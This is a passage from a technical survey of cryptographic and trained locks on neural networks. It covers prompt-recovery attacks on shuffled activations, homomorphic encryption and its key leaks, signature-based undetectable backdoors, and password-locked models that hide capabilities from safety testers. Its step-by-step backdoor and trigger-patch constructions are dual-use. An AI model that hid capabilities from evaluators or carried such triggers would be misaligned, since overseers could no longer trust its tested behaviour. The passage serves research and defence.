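An attacker doesn't need to find the original order of the shuffled activations. Shuffling leaves the numbers unchanged, so the attacker can sort both lists before comparing them. The designers of such schemes had argued that nobody could find the right order among so many. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and the number of ways to arrange them has about 13,000 digits.

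Suppose the shuffled activations are (0.7, 0.2, −1.3). The attacker tries the token "dog", which gives (0.9, 0.1, −0.4), and the token "cat", which gives (0.2, −1.3, 0.7). The observed numbers, sorted in increasing order, are (−1.3, 0.2, 0.7), which matches the sorted numbers for "cat" but not those for "dog". If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with all the remaining lists.

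Thomas and colleagues report nearly perfect recovery for three kinds of shuffling. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, from Ritual, the company where they work, gives PermLLM, STIP and Centaur as typical schemes of this type and says the attack takes only a few minutes. For STIP and Centaur, the attacker doesn't necessarily need the model's weights.

The theoretical security argument for STIP and Centaur relies on a statistical measure of how strongly the shuffled data depends on the original. Thomas and colleagues explain that the argument doesn't cover language models because the measure is an average over the data, whereas an attacker only has to check one guessed token at a time.

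*Hidden No More*, the version of this work published in 2025, reports that the attack still succeeds against various defences that add noise. It proposes a scheme called Cascade, which splits the prompt's tokens among several machines so that none of them receives enough to reconstruct the rest. Cascade withstood this attack and others that use trained models. But it has no cryptographic guarantee, and machines that pooled what they had received could presumably run the original attack.

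Another option is a secret rotation, which replaces each activation with a mixture of all of them. Sorting no longer helps an attacker, but a rotation doesn't change the length of a list of activations (the square root of the sum of its squared values) or the angle between two lists. An attacker could compare those instead. Researchers are still proposing schemes in this family, such as the one in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), which cites the attack.

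### Scrambling images

The simplest way to scramble images with a key is to shuffle the pixels of every picture in the same secret order and train the network on the shuffled pictures. An attacker who can get a few pictures of their own scrambled can easily work out the order. The attacker numbers the pixels in binary and makes one black-and-white picture for each binary digit, in which a pixel is white if that digit of its number is 1 and black if it is 0. After scrambling, the colours at any one position across the pictures give the binary number of the pixel that was moved there. Twenty pictures are enough for an image of a million pixels.

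InstaHide, which Huang, Song and colleagues published in 2020, avoids this by making new random choices for every picture. It is meant to let organisations train a network together without showing each other their images. The owner of a private image mixes it in random proportions with several others, some from a public collection, then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values, which run from −1 to 1. The network trains on these mixtures, with labels mixed in the same proportions.

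Carlini, Deng and colleagues broke InstaHide in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2021). They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which undoes most of the sign flipping because 0.3 and −0.3 both become 0.3. They then trained a network to detect whether two mixtures contained the same private image, and used its outputs to group the mixtures. Each private image appears in many mixtures, so its pixels are unknowns in a large set of equations, with the public images acting as noise. InstaHide's designers had released 5,000 mixtures as a challenge, and the attack recovered recognisable versions of the private images in under an hour on a single machine.

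InstaHide and the shuffling schemes fail for a similar reason. The network can use scrambled data only if the scrambling preserves a lot of the data's structure, and an attacker can use that structure too.

### Computing on ciphertexts

Fully homomorphic encryption guarantees that the server learns nothing about the inputs, the outputs or any value in between unless someone breaks the cryptography, according to Math ∩ Programming's *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026). HEIR is a Google tool that converts ordinary programs to run on encrypted data.

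Encrypted neural networks mostly use a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. Kern and colleagues set out its steps in full. In simplified form, the secret key is a number s, and a ciphertext is a pair of numbers (c0, c1) with

c0 + c1 · s = Δ · m + e (modulo Q).

Here m is the message, Δ is a fixed scaling factor, e is a small random error, and "modulo Q" means that the arithmetic wraps round to 0 at Q. The holder of s decrypts by calculating the left-hand side and dividing by Δ. The error makes the result slightly wrong, so CKKS is called an approximate scheme.

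For example, take Q = 10,000, Δ = 100 and s = 37. The user encrypts 2.5 with an error of 1, and 1.2 with an error of −2:

| Message | Δ · m + e | c0 | c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 251 | 374 | 4,321 |
| 1.2 | 118 | 3,622 | 2,608 |
| Sum, computed by the server | | 3,996 | 6,929 |

The server adds the two ciphertexts without access to s. The user then calculates 3,996 + 6,929 × 37 = 260,369, reduces it modulo 10,000 to get 369, and divides by 100 to get 3.69, which is 0.01 below the correct answer of 3.7.

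Anyone could find a key this small by trying every possibility. In the real scheme, s, c0 and c1 are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and one ciphertext holds thousands of numbers. Without the errors, an attacker who knew the message in a ciphertext could solve for s with simple algebra. The errors make breaking the scheme as hard as solving a lattice problem called ring learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

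Multiplication is harder than addition because the product of two ciphertexts contains a term in s². To get back to an ordinary ciphertext, the server needs an evaluation key, which is an encryption of s² under s. The product also has a scale of Δ² instead of Δ, so the server divides by Δ. Each division uses up one of a limited number of levels. A deep network runs out of levels, so the server has to refresh the ciphertexts through bootstrapping, the most computationally demanding part of CKKS according to *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026).

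That work runs Llama 2 7B on inputs in which only some tokens are secret. This saves less computation than one might expect, because the model's attention step compares tokens in pairs and the result is encrypted if either token is. Suppose the last 100 tokens of a 4,000-token input are secret. They are involved in about 395,000 comparisons, compared with about 5,000 if they were the whole prompt.

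### ReLU on encrypted numbers

ReLU has to distinguish positive numbers from negative ones, and the server can't see which is which. With only addition and multiplication, the server can compute polynomials, so designers replace ReLU with a polynomial that stays close to it over a chosen range. Between −1 and 1, a reasonable choice is

0.469x² + 0.5x + 0.094.

At x = 1 the polynomial gives 1.06 instead of 1, and at x = 0 it gives 0.09 instead of 0. A higher-degree polynomial would be more accurate, but it would need more multiplications and therefore more levels.

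Outside the range, the polynomial quickly becomes inaccurate. At x = 10 it gives 52 instead of 10. If that result went straight into another such step, the output would be about 1,300, and after a third step about 780,000. This overflow makes the decrypted answer useless, although the encryption still hides the data. Kern and colleagues point out that inputs that cause an overflow can look reasonable.

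A designer can choose a wider range, but Park, Park and colleagues report in slides on their Llama 2 system that large activations make bootstrapping less precise and require higher-degree polynomials, which take more computation. Kern and colleagues calculate ranges that rule out overflow. They also give each neuron its own polynomial, which reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7 in their experiments. They prove that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is easier to approximate because it has no sharp bend.

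Another scheme, TFHE, encrypts small whole numbers and can compute ReLU with a lookup table. Its bootstrapping step can replace an encrypted number with the matching table entry. This gives the exact value, but the tables are practical only for numbers of a few bits, and the server can no longer process thousands of numbers in one ciphertext. Overflow is also different, because a sum that is too large wraps round. With four-bit numbers from −8 to 7, 7 + 2 becomes −7, so ReLU returns 0 instead of 9.

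The server could also send the encrypted sums back to the user, who decrypts them, applies ReLU and encrypts the results again. This shows the user the network's intermediate values, which may reveal the provider's weights, so some providers' schemes shuffle them first. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, broke this defence. (They are Jiseung Kim and Hyung Tae Lee, not the pair who attacked neural AES.)

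### When the answer reveals the key

*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that a CKKS user can give away the secret key by sharing a decrypted result, because the result contains the error that protected the key.

In the example above, the server has the ciphertext (3,996, 6,929). If the user tells the server that the answer was 3.69, the server can solve 3,996 + 6,929 · s ≡ 369 (mod 10,000), and the only solution is s = 37. The real attack solves the same kind of equation with polynomials, and worked against the main CKKS software libraries at the time.

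If the user reports 3.7, the equation gives s = 1,206, which is wrong. Rounding alone is not a reliable defence, because the server could try the few values close to 3.7. The standard fix is to add random noise much larger than the existing error to a result before sharing it. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this noise has to cover the largest error the calculation could produce. They recovered keys from software that added only enough noise to cover typical errors. The extra noise reduces precision, and the user has to choose larger parameters to compensate.

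This attack mainly threatens applications that publish numerical results, such as statistics computed from encrypted records. It doesn't affect a user who keeps the answers private. Someone who posts a chatbot's reply reveals only the chosen tokens, not the raw numbers with their errors.

### Bel-0

On November 30, 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B under fully homomorphic encryption on eight Nvidia B200 graphics chips. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) gives its speed as about two tokens per second, after an initial wait of up to five seconds. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact 1.7 tokens per second, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Faisal (2026) writes in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot, and that it uses the CKKS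 encryption scheme with the model's original weights and chooses each next token under encryption.

Progress has been quick. In 2025, *EncryptedLLM* measured only a single encrypted pass through GPT-2, and *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) described existing systems as "far from practical deployment". De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, says Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

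The preview does not yet keep anyone's data private. According to Belfort's account of the limitations, all users share one secret key, and the appendix to its white paper gives the seed for generating it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext, including Belfort, can therefore decrypt it, although De Poorter states in the announcement that only the user holds the key. Belfort invites visitors to its chat page to "try a sensitive question" but also warns them not to submit real sensitive data.

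Belfort says it uses a shared key because the evaluation keys are so large. The server needs a set of about 45 GB for every secret key, and each user would have to upload their own set once. Testers have run Bel-0 with individual keys, and Belfort plans to give every user or organisation its own in future releases. The preview is good evidence that an encrypted language model can run at this speed, but it has not shown that a service can manage separate keys for many users.

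Other limits come from the amount of computation required. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and prompt and answer together at most 513. Each conversation is limited to one question and one answer, and the eight chips serve one user at a time. Belfort estimates that several users sharing a single chip could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, which is still about $360 per million tokens. It recommends the present system for work that can run overnight, such as classifying documents.

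Even when users have their own keys, each request reveals its arrival time, source network address and size to the server. Users also have to trust the program that encrypts their data on their own device.

A user also cannot tell whether the server ran the right model. Homomorphic encryption allows anyone to alter a ciphertext in a controlled way. In the earlier example, a server that added 100 to c0 would raise the decrypted answer by exactly 1 without knowing the answer. Belfort says it offers no proof of correct computation and that conventional AI services don't either.

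The table compares the designs, with separate rows for the two kinds of scrambling.

| Design | What it hides, and from whom | Who can still read the data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural cipher in the first layers | The request, from networks, storage and the software in front of the model | Whoever runs the model or can see its activations | About 2% more time for GPT-2 Large on a large workload, about a fifth on a short one |
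| Mixed images (InstaHide) | Private training images, from casual viewers only | Anyone who collects enough mixtures | Little extra computation |
| Shuffled activations (PermLLM, STIP, Centaur) | The prompt, from outsiders | A party that receives the activations and can run the model | Extra communication, but far less than fully cryptographic protocols |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | The request, the answer and everything in between, from the operator and the cloud provider | Only holders of the secret key, which in the Bel-0 preview means anyone | For Bel-0, eight B200 chips per user at 1.7 tokens per second, and 45 GB of evaluation keys |

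## Checking a digital signature inside the network

To check that a request is authorised, a network can verify a signature sent with it, using a public verification key stored in the network's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues worked out this design in 2022 as a backdoor, but the same circuit can serve as an authorisation check.

### One network with two possible outputs

In the 2022 construction, the network reads its input as a message w, a single bit y, and a string σ in the place where a signature would go. Two calculations then run side by side. The original classifier h computes its usual answer, a number from −1 to 1, and a verification circuit checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y under the public key vk. A selector at the end decides which result the network h′ returns:

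- h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts
- h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The holder of the private key can take any w, choose y = 0 to get +1 or y = 1 to get −1, sign the pair (w, y) and write the signature into σ. If the signature has n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. For an authorisation check, the designer changes the outputs so that the network returns the model's answer if the signature is valid and a refusal otherwise.

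Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler version without a signature. It divides the input coordinates into n groups and compares the parity of each group with a secret pattern of n bits. A given input passes with probability 2^−n, and anyone who knows the pattern can make any input pass by changing at most one coordinate per group. But unlike a signature scheme, this version lets anyone who knows the groups work out the whole pattern from a single passing input.

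Goldwasser and colleagues fit the verification of certain lattice-based signatures into four layers that run in parallel with the classifier, so the check need not make the network deeper.

### Undetectable and non-replicable

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. Let A be such a program, which examines a model and outputs 0 or 1. With query access, the definition requires that

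|Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h′ = 1]| is negligible in n.

The superscript means that A can query the model, and "negligible" means smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c once n is large enough. The condition for weight access is the same, except that A receives all the weights.

The signature construction meets the condition only for query access. Someone who reads the weights might recognise the verification circuit but still could not trigger it, because finding an input on which h and h′ differ requires a valid signature. This is enough for an authorisation check that the owner has announced, unless someone with the file removes the check.

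Non-replicability means that seeing valid inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The definition compares an attacker who has the model and many inputs prepared by the key holder with an attacker who has only the model. The prepared inputs must give at most a negligible advantage in finding a new pair of similar inputs that get different answers. The comparison is needed because ordinary classifiers often have such pairs, and an attacker might find one without the prepared inputs. The definition covers only new inputs, so it does not rule out resending an old one.

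The 2022 constructions that hide a backdoor from someone who has all the weights do not have this second property. Their key is a fixed list of numbers that the holder adds to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the addition can recover the key by subtraction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) add that in one of these constructions an outsider can find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who has the weights.

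### Why an attack would forge a signature

If a program can tell h′ from h by sending queries, it must at some point send an input that contains a valid signature, because the two models agree on every other input. Someone who knows only the public key could then forge a signature by building h′, running the program on it and using the public key to find the query that contains a valid signature.

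The argument for non-replicability has two cases. If the attacker's new input contains a valid signature, that signature is a forgery. This holds even if the key holder has already signed the same message, because the proof uses strong unforgeability, under which a second signature on an old message is also a forgery.

If the new input contains no valid signature, it works because of a weakness in the original classifier. The key holder's inputs gave the attacker no real help, because an attacker without them could have found the same weakness by generating a new key pair, putting the new public key into the model and preparing their own sample inputs.

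### Signatures that are not bits

Shamir objects that this analysis allows only zeros and ones as inputs. He calls it "technically correct" but says "they missed all the fun". An unforgeable signature scheme guarantees that nobody can find a new string of bits that passes, but this guarantee doesn't cover strings that contain other values, such as 0.5.

Goldwasser and colleagues remark that their construction extends to real numbers, for instance by treating the sign of each number as a bit. This works for threshold neurons, which can compute a sign exactly because their output jumps from 0 to 1 when their weighted sum reaches a limit. Goldwasser and colleagues use such neurons in their general result about turning circuits into networks. A ReLU network is continuous and cannot make that jump, so Shamir's objection holds for it.

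A toy verifier shows what can go wrong. It accepts a two-bit signature (s1, s2) only if s1 equals s2 and s1 also equals NOT s2. No pair of bits can do both, so on bits nobody can ever forge a signature. Built from ReLUs, the first condition is 1 − |s1 − s2|, the second is 1 − |s1 − (1 − s2)|, and the AND neuron combines them:

| Signature | First condition | Second condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
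| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network accepts (0.5, 0.5) because 0.5 equals its own negation.

Large numbers can do even more damage. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a signer can send the full record of the verification calculation, so the network only has to check each small step and take the AND of the results. If a designer builds this check from corner functions and the calculation has 1,000 steps, the final AND is ReLU(c1 + … + c1000 − 999), where each c is 1 if its step is correct.

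One step might be a AND b = c. The network checks it by adding four corner functions, one for each correct row of the AND table. If the attacker sends a = 501 and b = c = 0, two of these functions return 501 and 499, which add up to 1,000. The output is then at least 1 even if every other step is wrong. Clipping the inputs to between 0 and 1 stops this forgery, but the toy verifier would still accept (0.5, 0.5).

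### Restoring the reduction

A signature check has no secret key to protect, so Shamir gives a different guarantee from the one for AES. Anyone who can find a real-valued signature that passes the protected verifier can also find a binary signature that passes the original.

The protective layers are the same as for AES. STEP pushes each input towards 0 or 1, and MASK sets the output to 0 when an input lies in the middle third of that range. Suppose an attacker finds an input for which the protected verifier's output is above 0.

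1. No coordinate lies strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, since MASK would then be at least 1 and the output would be 0.
2. STEP therefore turned every coordinate into an exact bit, and the attacker can do the same rounding by hand.
3. The inner verifier must have returned 1 on those bits, because subtracting MASK from 0 and applying ReLU gives 0.

The rounded string is a valid signature under the ordinary scheme. If the message and signature are new, the attacker has forged a signature and needed only rounding beyond the attack on the network. For the toy signature (0.5, 0.5), MASK is 2 and the output is 0. As Kim and Lee showed for AES, the guarantee for exact real numbers does not carry over to floating point, so a protected verifier also needs their clamp.

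The protected verifier rounds its inputs to bits, so someone who has recorded a valid signature can change a 1 in it to 40 and the verifier still returns 1. A system that looks for repeated requests should therefore compare the rounded bits, because the raw inputs would differ.

The message is also vulnerable if the verifier checks rounded bits but the model reads the raw input. An attacker could take a signed message, replace some of its ones with 40, and have the model process numbers that nobody signed. The designer can prevent this by giving the model the same rounded bits that the verifier checked.

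### A signature check for image classifiers

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) tests a signature check on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. In its authentication scheme, the user sends a batch of images and a private signing key. The system turns a corner of the first image into a message, signs it with the user's key and checks the signature against the stored public key. If the signature is valid, the system returns the classifier's answers. Otherwise, it uses a hash to pick a class for each image and swaps that class's score with the highest one.

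They used two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and ImageNet with 1,000:

| Dataset | Accuracy with a valid key | Accuracy without one | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 9.91% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

The accuracy with a valid key is the same as for the unmodified classifier, and without one it is no better than guessing. But these figures count only whether the top class is right. Someone who sees all the scores may be able to undo the swap with two queries, if the hash depends on the key that the user supplied, as the pseudocode suggests. Suppose the true scores for an image are 8 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for ship and 2 for frog, and the attacker sends it with two different wrong keys:

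| Query | Cat | Dog | Ship | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong key, hash picks ship | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Second wrong key, hash picks frog | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Ship and frog score highest only because the hash selected them. Cat is the only other class whose score changed, so it is the true answer. The service could prevent this inference by returning only the top class.

The verifier in these tests is an ordinary program running beside the classifier, not a circuit made of its neurons. Attackers therefore can't exploit it with fractions such as 0.5, but the experiments don't test whether a neural verifier would be secure. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes work only against attackers with query access.

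Asking users for their private keys is a more basic flaw, because it gives up the main advantage of signatures. The operator, or an intruder on its servers, can copy the key from one request and sign anything in the user's name, so the key protects the user no better than a password. Users could avoid this by signing on their own devices and sending only the signature.

Signatures also take up space in the input. In a separate backdoor experiment, Ngo and colleagues hid the message and signature in the lowest bits of an image's pixels. Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, has 64-byte signatures, which fit into a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, an early version of the ML-DSA standard, needs 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits, which is more than six bits for each of the image's 3,072 values. On ImageNet, extracting a Dilithium2 signature and its message took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18.

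### Replays and mixed batches

Signing on the user's device would not be enough in this scheme, because the signature covers only a corner of about 5 by 5 pixels. An attacker who intercepted one signed request could reuse its signature for any number of queries. They could put the request's first image first in their own batch, and the system would return true answers for the whole batch. They could also paste the signed corner onto another image. The corner is only about 25 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet picture at the size used here, so the classifier would probably still recognise the rest.

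Mixed batches would cause problems even without an attacker. Online services often merge requests from several users into one batch to use their hardware efficiently. If the system checks only the first image, outsiders get true answers whenever an authorised user's image comes first, and authorised users get wrong answers whenever an outsider's image comes first.

A separate signature for each request, covering all of its content, solves both problems, as in the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues. An attacker could still resend the complete request. Non-replicability does not rule this out, and a network that keeps no record of earlier requests must treat the same input the same way every time. The harm is small for an image classifier, since the attacker only gets an old answer again, but it could be serious for a model that makes payments.

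To stop replays, each request needs something new, such as a random number that the system issues and the user signs along with the request. The system also gives the network this number for comparison. A trusted component outside the network has to generate the number and keep the attacker from choosing it. A neural signature check can therefore prove that a key holder approved a request at some time, but it can't prove on its own that the request isn't a replay.

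### Proving who trained a model

An owner can also use keyed inputs to show that a suspected copy of a model is theirs. Ngo and colleagues took 100 images of handwritten digits and had the verifier return a preset label for each image that came with a valid signature. With valid signatures, all 100 outputs matched the preset labels. Without them, 14% matched on the CIFAR-10 model and none on the ImageNet model.

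In another test, each of 100 users received a copy with its own set of labels, so that a leaked copy could be traced. Each copy matched all of its own labels and at most 23% of any other user's. These marks are in the separate verifier, so fine-tuning the classifier can't erase them, but they can't identify a stolen copy if the thief removes the verifier.

Bogdanov and colleagues put the mark into the weights of the network's first layer, which are random and fixed. The layer has fewer outputs than inputs. The trainer first chooses a secret list z of ones and minus ones, then draws each neuron's weights at random on the condition that the neuron's weighted sum of z is very close to 0. For example, with z = (1, −1, 1, 1) a neuron could have the weights (0.8, 1.3, −0.4, 0.9), since 0.8 − 1.3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.

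To prove provenance, the trainer reveals z. Anyone can then query the model on z and on a list of zeros, and check that the two outputs are almost identical. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody else can efficiently find a list like z, even with all the weights. In a test on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted list gave an output of length 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best list found by three search algorithms gave one of length 0.03.

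The proof depends on the inputs being whole numbers. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs always sends some nonzero lists of real numbers to exactly 0, and anyone can find them with simple algebra. One such list for the neuron above is (1.3, −0.8, 0, 0). Whoever checks the proof must therefore reject anything but whole numbers in the permitted range, which is easy because the check runs in ordinary software.

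The mark is also hard to detect if the first layer has far more inputs (n) than outputs (m), because no test of any kind can tell a marked model from an unmarked one with an advantage much above √(m/n). Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs and 256 outputs. A classifier built on the resulting network reached about 89% accuracy, against at most 84% for purely linear models, so the fixed layer did not make the network useless. But √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the bound guarantees little secrecy at that size.

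Revealing z works as proof only once, because anyone who has seen it can present it again. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer show that they know such a list without revealing it.

The theorem also applies only to someone who must find a proof without changing the model. A thief who edits the first layer could choose another list, z′, and subtract from each neuron's weights the component that keeps z′ from giving 0. With 784 inputs, this changes the layer by only about 1/28 of its size and generally invalidates the owner's original proof. The owner would then need other evidence, such as a dated copy of the model.

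### Removing a keyed function without finding it

Keyed functions can also hide capabilities from a model's testers, according to research quoted in *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models* (Schneier, 2026). A buyer who can't detect a hidden function may still be able to neutralise it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

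The method comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and has the program compute 20 + 57 = 77 and 30 − 57 = 73 (modulo 100). The program then adds 77 and 73 to get 50. All three steps are correct in about 61% of attempts. A majority vote over many attempts with new random numbers is therefore almost certainly right, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

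The same idea works for a model if the true labels are close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks random points that together determine the answer for the input of interest, queries the model on those points and combines the results. Each point alone looks like ordinary data, so a model with good average accuracy usually labels it correctly. A random point also almost never contains a valid signature, so a signature-based backdoor stays inactive.

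This defence needs only query access, and the buyer can test any assumption it makes about the model. It also assumes that the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function or, for yes-or-no inputs, to a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees.

An older defence is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers. The 2022 work on backdoors found that this fails if the key holder's changes are larger than the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an attacker targeting one input can also corrupt the model's answers on everything near it. Querying points spread over the whole range of data avoids this weakness.

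Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the method doesn't yet extend to large language models, whose answers don't follow a linear function or a shallow decision tree. It also can't get answers from a model that refuses unsigned requests, because the random queries carry no signature.

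## Locks trained into a network or keyed to its weights

A trained lock comes from training or editing a model's weights and needs no signature check. The secret that opens it can be a password in the prompt, a patterned patch in the corner of an image, or a list of instructions for rearranging the weights. These locks have no cryptographic proof of security, so the evidence that they resist attack comes almost entirely from experiments, and in most cases the locks' designers chose the attacks.

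### A password in the prompt

Password-locked models began as a tool for safety testing. Before releasing a language model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, and a model that hides a dangerous ability would pass. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities behind a password to see whether testers could bring them out without it.

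Each model was trained on two sets of examples with the same kind of prompts. In one set, each prompt had a password before and after it, and the answer came from a strong model. In the other, there was no password, and the answer came from a much weaker model. For programming tasks, the locked model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. After training, the locked model wrote good code when given the password and imitated the weak model otherwise.

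Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models (trained them a little further) on correct solutions without the password. On tasks with long answers, one such demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than 4. Only MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

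The lock is this weak because the skill is still in the weights. The password training only teaches the model when to use the skill, and a few examples of good work without the password teach it to use the skill without the password too. This would also explain why demonstrations of one easily recognised type of problem improved the answers to other types, and why fine-tuning could even bring out abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with different passwords.

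An attacker without good demonstrations can still recover some of the hidden ability, but with more difficulty. Fine-tuning on solutions by Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level, though not to their full ability. An attacker who can only judge answers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. This recovered most of the hidden performance when training could start from reasonable examples. Demonstrations that were often wrong gave poorer results, no matter how many there were. An ability that no attacker can demonstrate or judge would therefore be the hardest to recover.

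### Passwords for chosen knowledge

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers ordinary questions from anyone but discusses a protected subject, such as medicine, only if the system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's message) contains a password of ten random tokens.

The training uses pairs of answers, one detailed and one a refusal. For a medical question with the key, the detailed answer is the preferred one, and without the key it is the refusal. For a question x, a key k, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the training minimises

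−log σ( β · log[ f(y₊ | k, x) / f₀(y₊ | k, x) ] − β · log[ f(y₋ | k, x) / f₀(y₋ | k, x) ] ).

Here f is the probability the model gives an answer, f₀ is that probability before this training, σ is the sigmoid function, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The value falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The medical version used about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum, with a fifth kept back for testing. Liu and colleagues report that the key controlled access effectively and that the model kept its general abilities.

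An attacker can't feasibly guess the whole key, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^51 possible ten-token keys. But a network doesn't compare strings exactly, as a login program does. The training examples contain either the full key or no key at all, so the method doesn't guarantee that the model will reject a key with nine correct tokens. If the model's refusals weakened a little with each correct token, an attacker could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 1.28 million tries.

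Fine-tuning is the more serious threat. El Feghali and colleagues point out that any lock with its key in the prompt is weak in the same way as password-locked models, because an attacker can train the model to show the locked behaviour without the key. Their evidence is the experiments on password-locked models, so SudoLM may take a different number of examples to unlock.

### Scrambling the hidden numbers

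*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines passwords with scrambling. The model learns to answer normally after the right password and to output a fixed block message otherwise. General, programming and maths requests have separate passwords. A hook, which is a small program attached to the model, also scrambles the numbers that enter the output layer by shuffling them, flipping some signs and applying three reflections. The hook derives a new scramble for each request from a secret on the server and reverses it for authorised users.

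Unscrambling reverses the scrambling exactly, and the answers to six test prompts stayed identical under five different scrambles. The two steps cancel out, so the hook contributes nothing to an authorised user's answer. Someone with the model file can run the model without the hook and read the unscrambled numbers, leaving only the password training to stop them. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass the hook and describes K-OTG as practical access control that doesn't provide cryptographic secrecy.

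The lock works when the hook is in place. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was about 30 with the key and about a million without it. The scores of zero on other tasks are weaker evidence of the scrambling's effect, because in normal operation the server answers unauthorised requests with the block message instead of generating text. The right password unlocked its own type of request in at least 91% of cases, but a password for one type also unlocked another in up to 10%.

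Khan's tests used only about 20 examples each, so they give only a rough estimate of how the lock affects performance for authorised users. On school maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 94% correct to 67%, while the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 35% to 40%. The hook also slowed both models by about 40%.

*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) mixes a secret signal into a network's intermediate values and trains the network to reject inputs paired with a wrong signal. Yan explicitly does not claim cryptographic security. Fine-tuning a locked digit classifier on 50 labelled images without the key restored its accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained from scratch on the same images.

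### A detector and a disruptor

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, lock a finished image model by editing a few of its weights. They need neither further training nor the original training data. A user unlocks the model by pasting a small patterned patch into a corner of each image. The designer builds the basic lock as follows:

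1. **Detector.** In a fairly early layer, replace a neuron that has small weights with one whose weights point in a random direction.
2. **Trigger patch.** Adjust the pixels in one corner of an image, step by step, until the detector responds as strongly as possible.
3. **Threshold.** Choose the detector's constant so that it outputs 0 for ordinary images and a positive number for the patch.
4. **Connection.** In each later layer, reserve a neuron that simply copies the detector's output forward.
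5. **Disruptor.** Replace the constants in the last layer, one per class, with random ones. Connect the detector's signal to this layer with weights that restore the original constants when the signal arrives.

If b is the list of original constants, r the random ones and γ the strength of the signal, the weights in the last step are w = (b − r)/γ. With the patch, the last layer receives r + γw = b, as it did before the edit. Without the patch, it receives r. Here is an example with three classes and γ = 5:

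| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants, b | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random constants, r | 40 | −25 | 10 |
| Weights on the signal, w | −7.98 | 4.96 | −1.94 |
| Constants in effect without the patch | 40 | −25 | 10 |
| Constants in effect with the patch | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Without the patch, "cat" starts so far ahead that the model gives this answer for almost every picture.

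Ordinary images barely activate the detector because its weights point in a random direction in a high-dimensional space. A neuron that covers a 3-by-3 area in 64 channels has 576 weights. In 576 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√576, or 0.04. The patch activates the detector because the designer shaped it to fit those weights.

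### What the theorems on false positives cover

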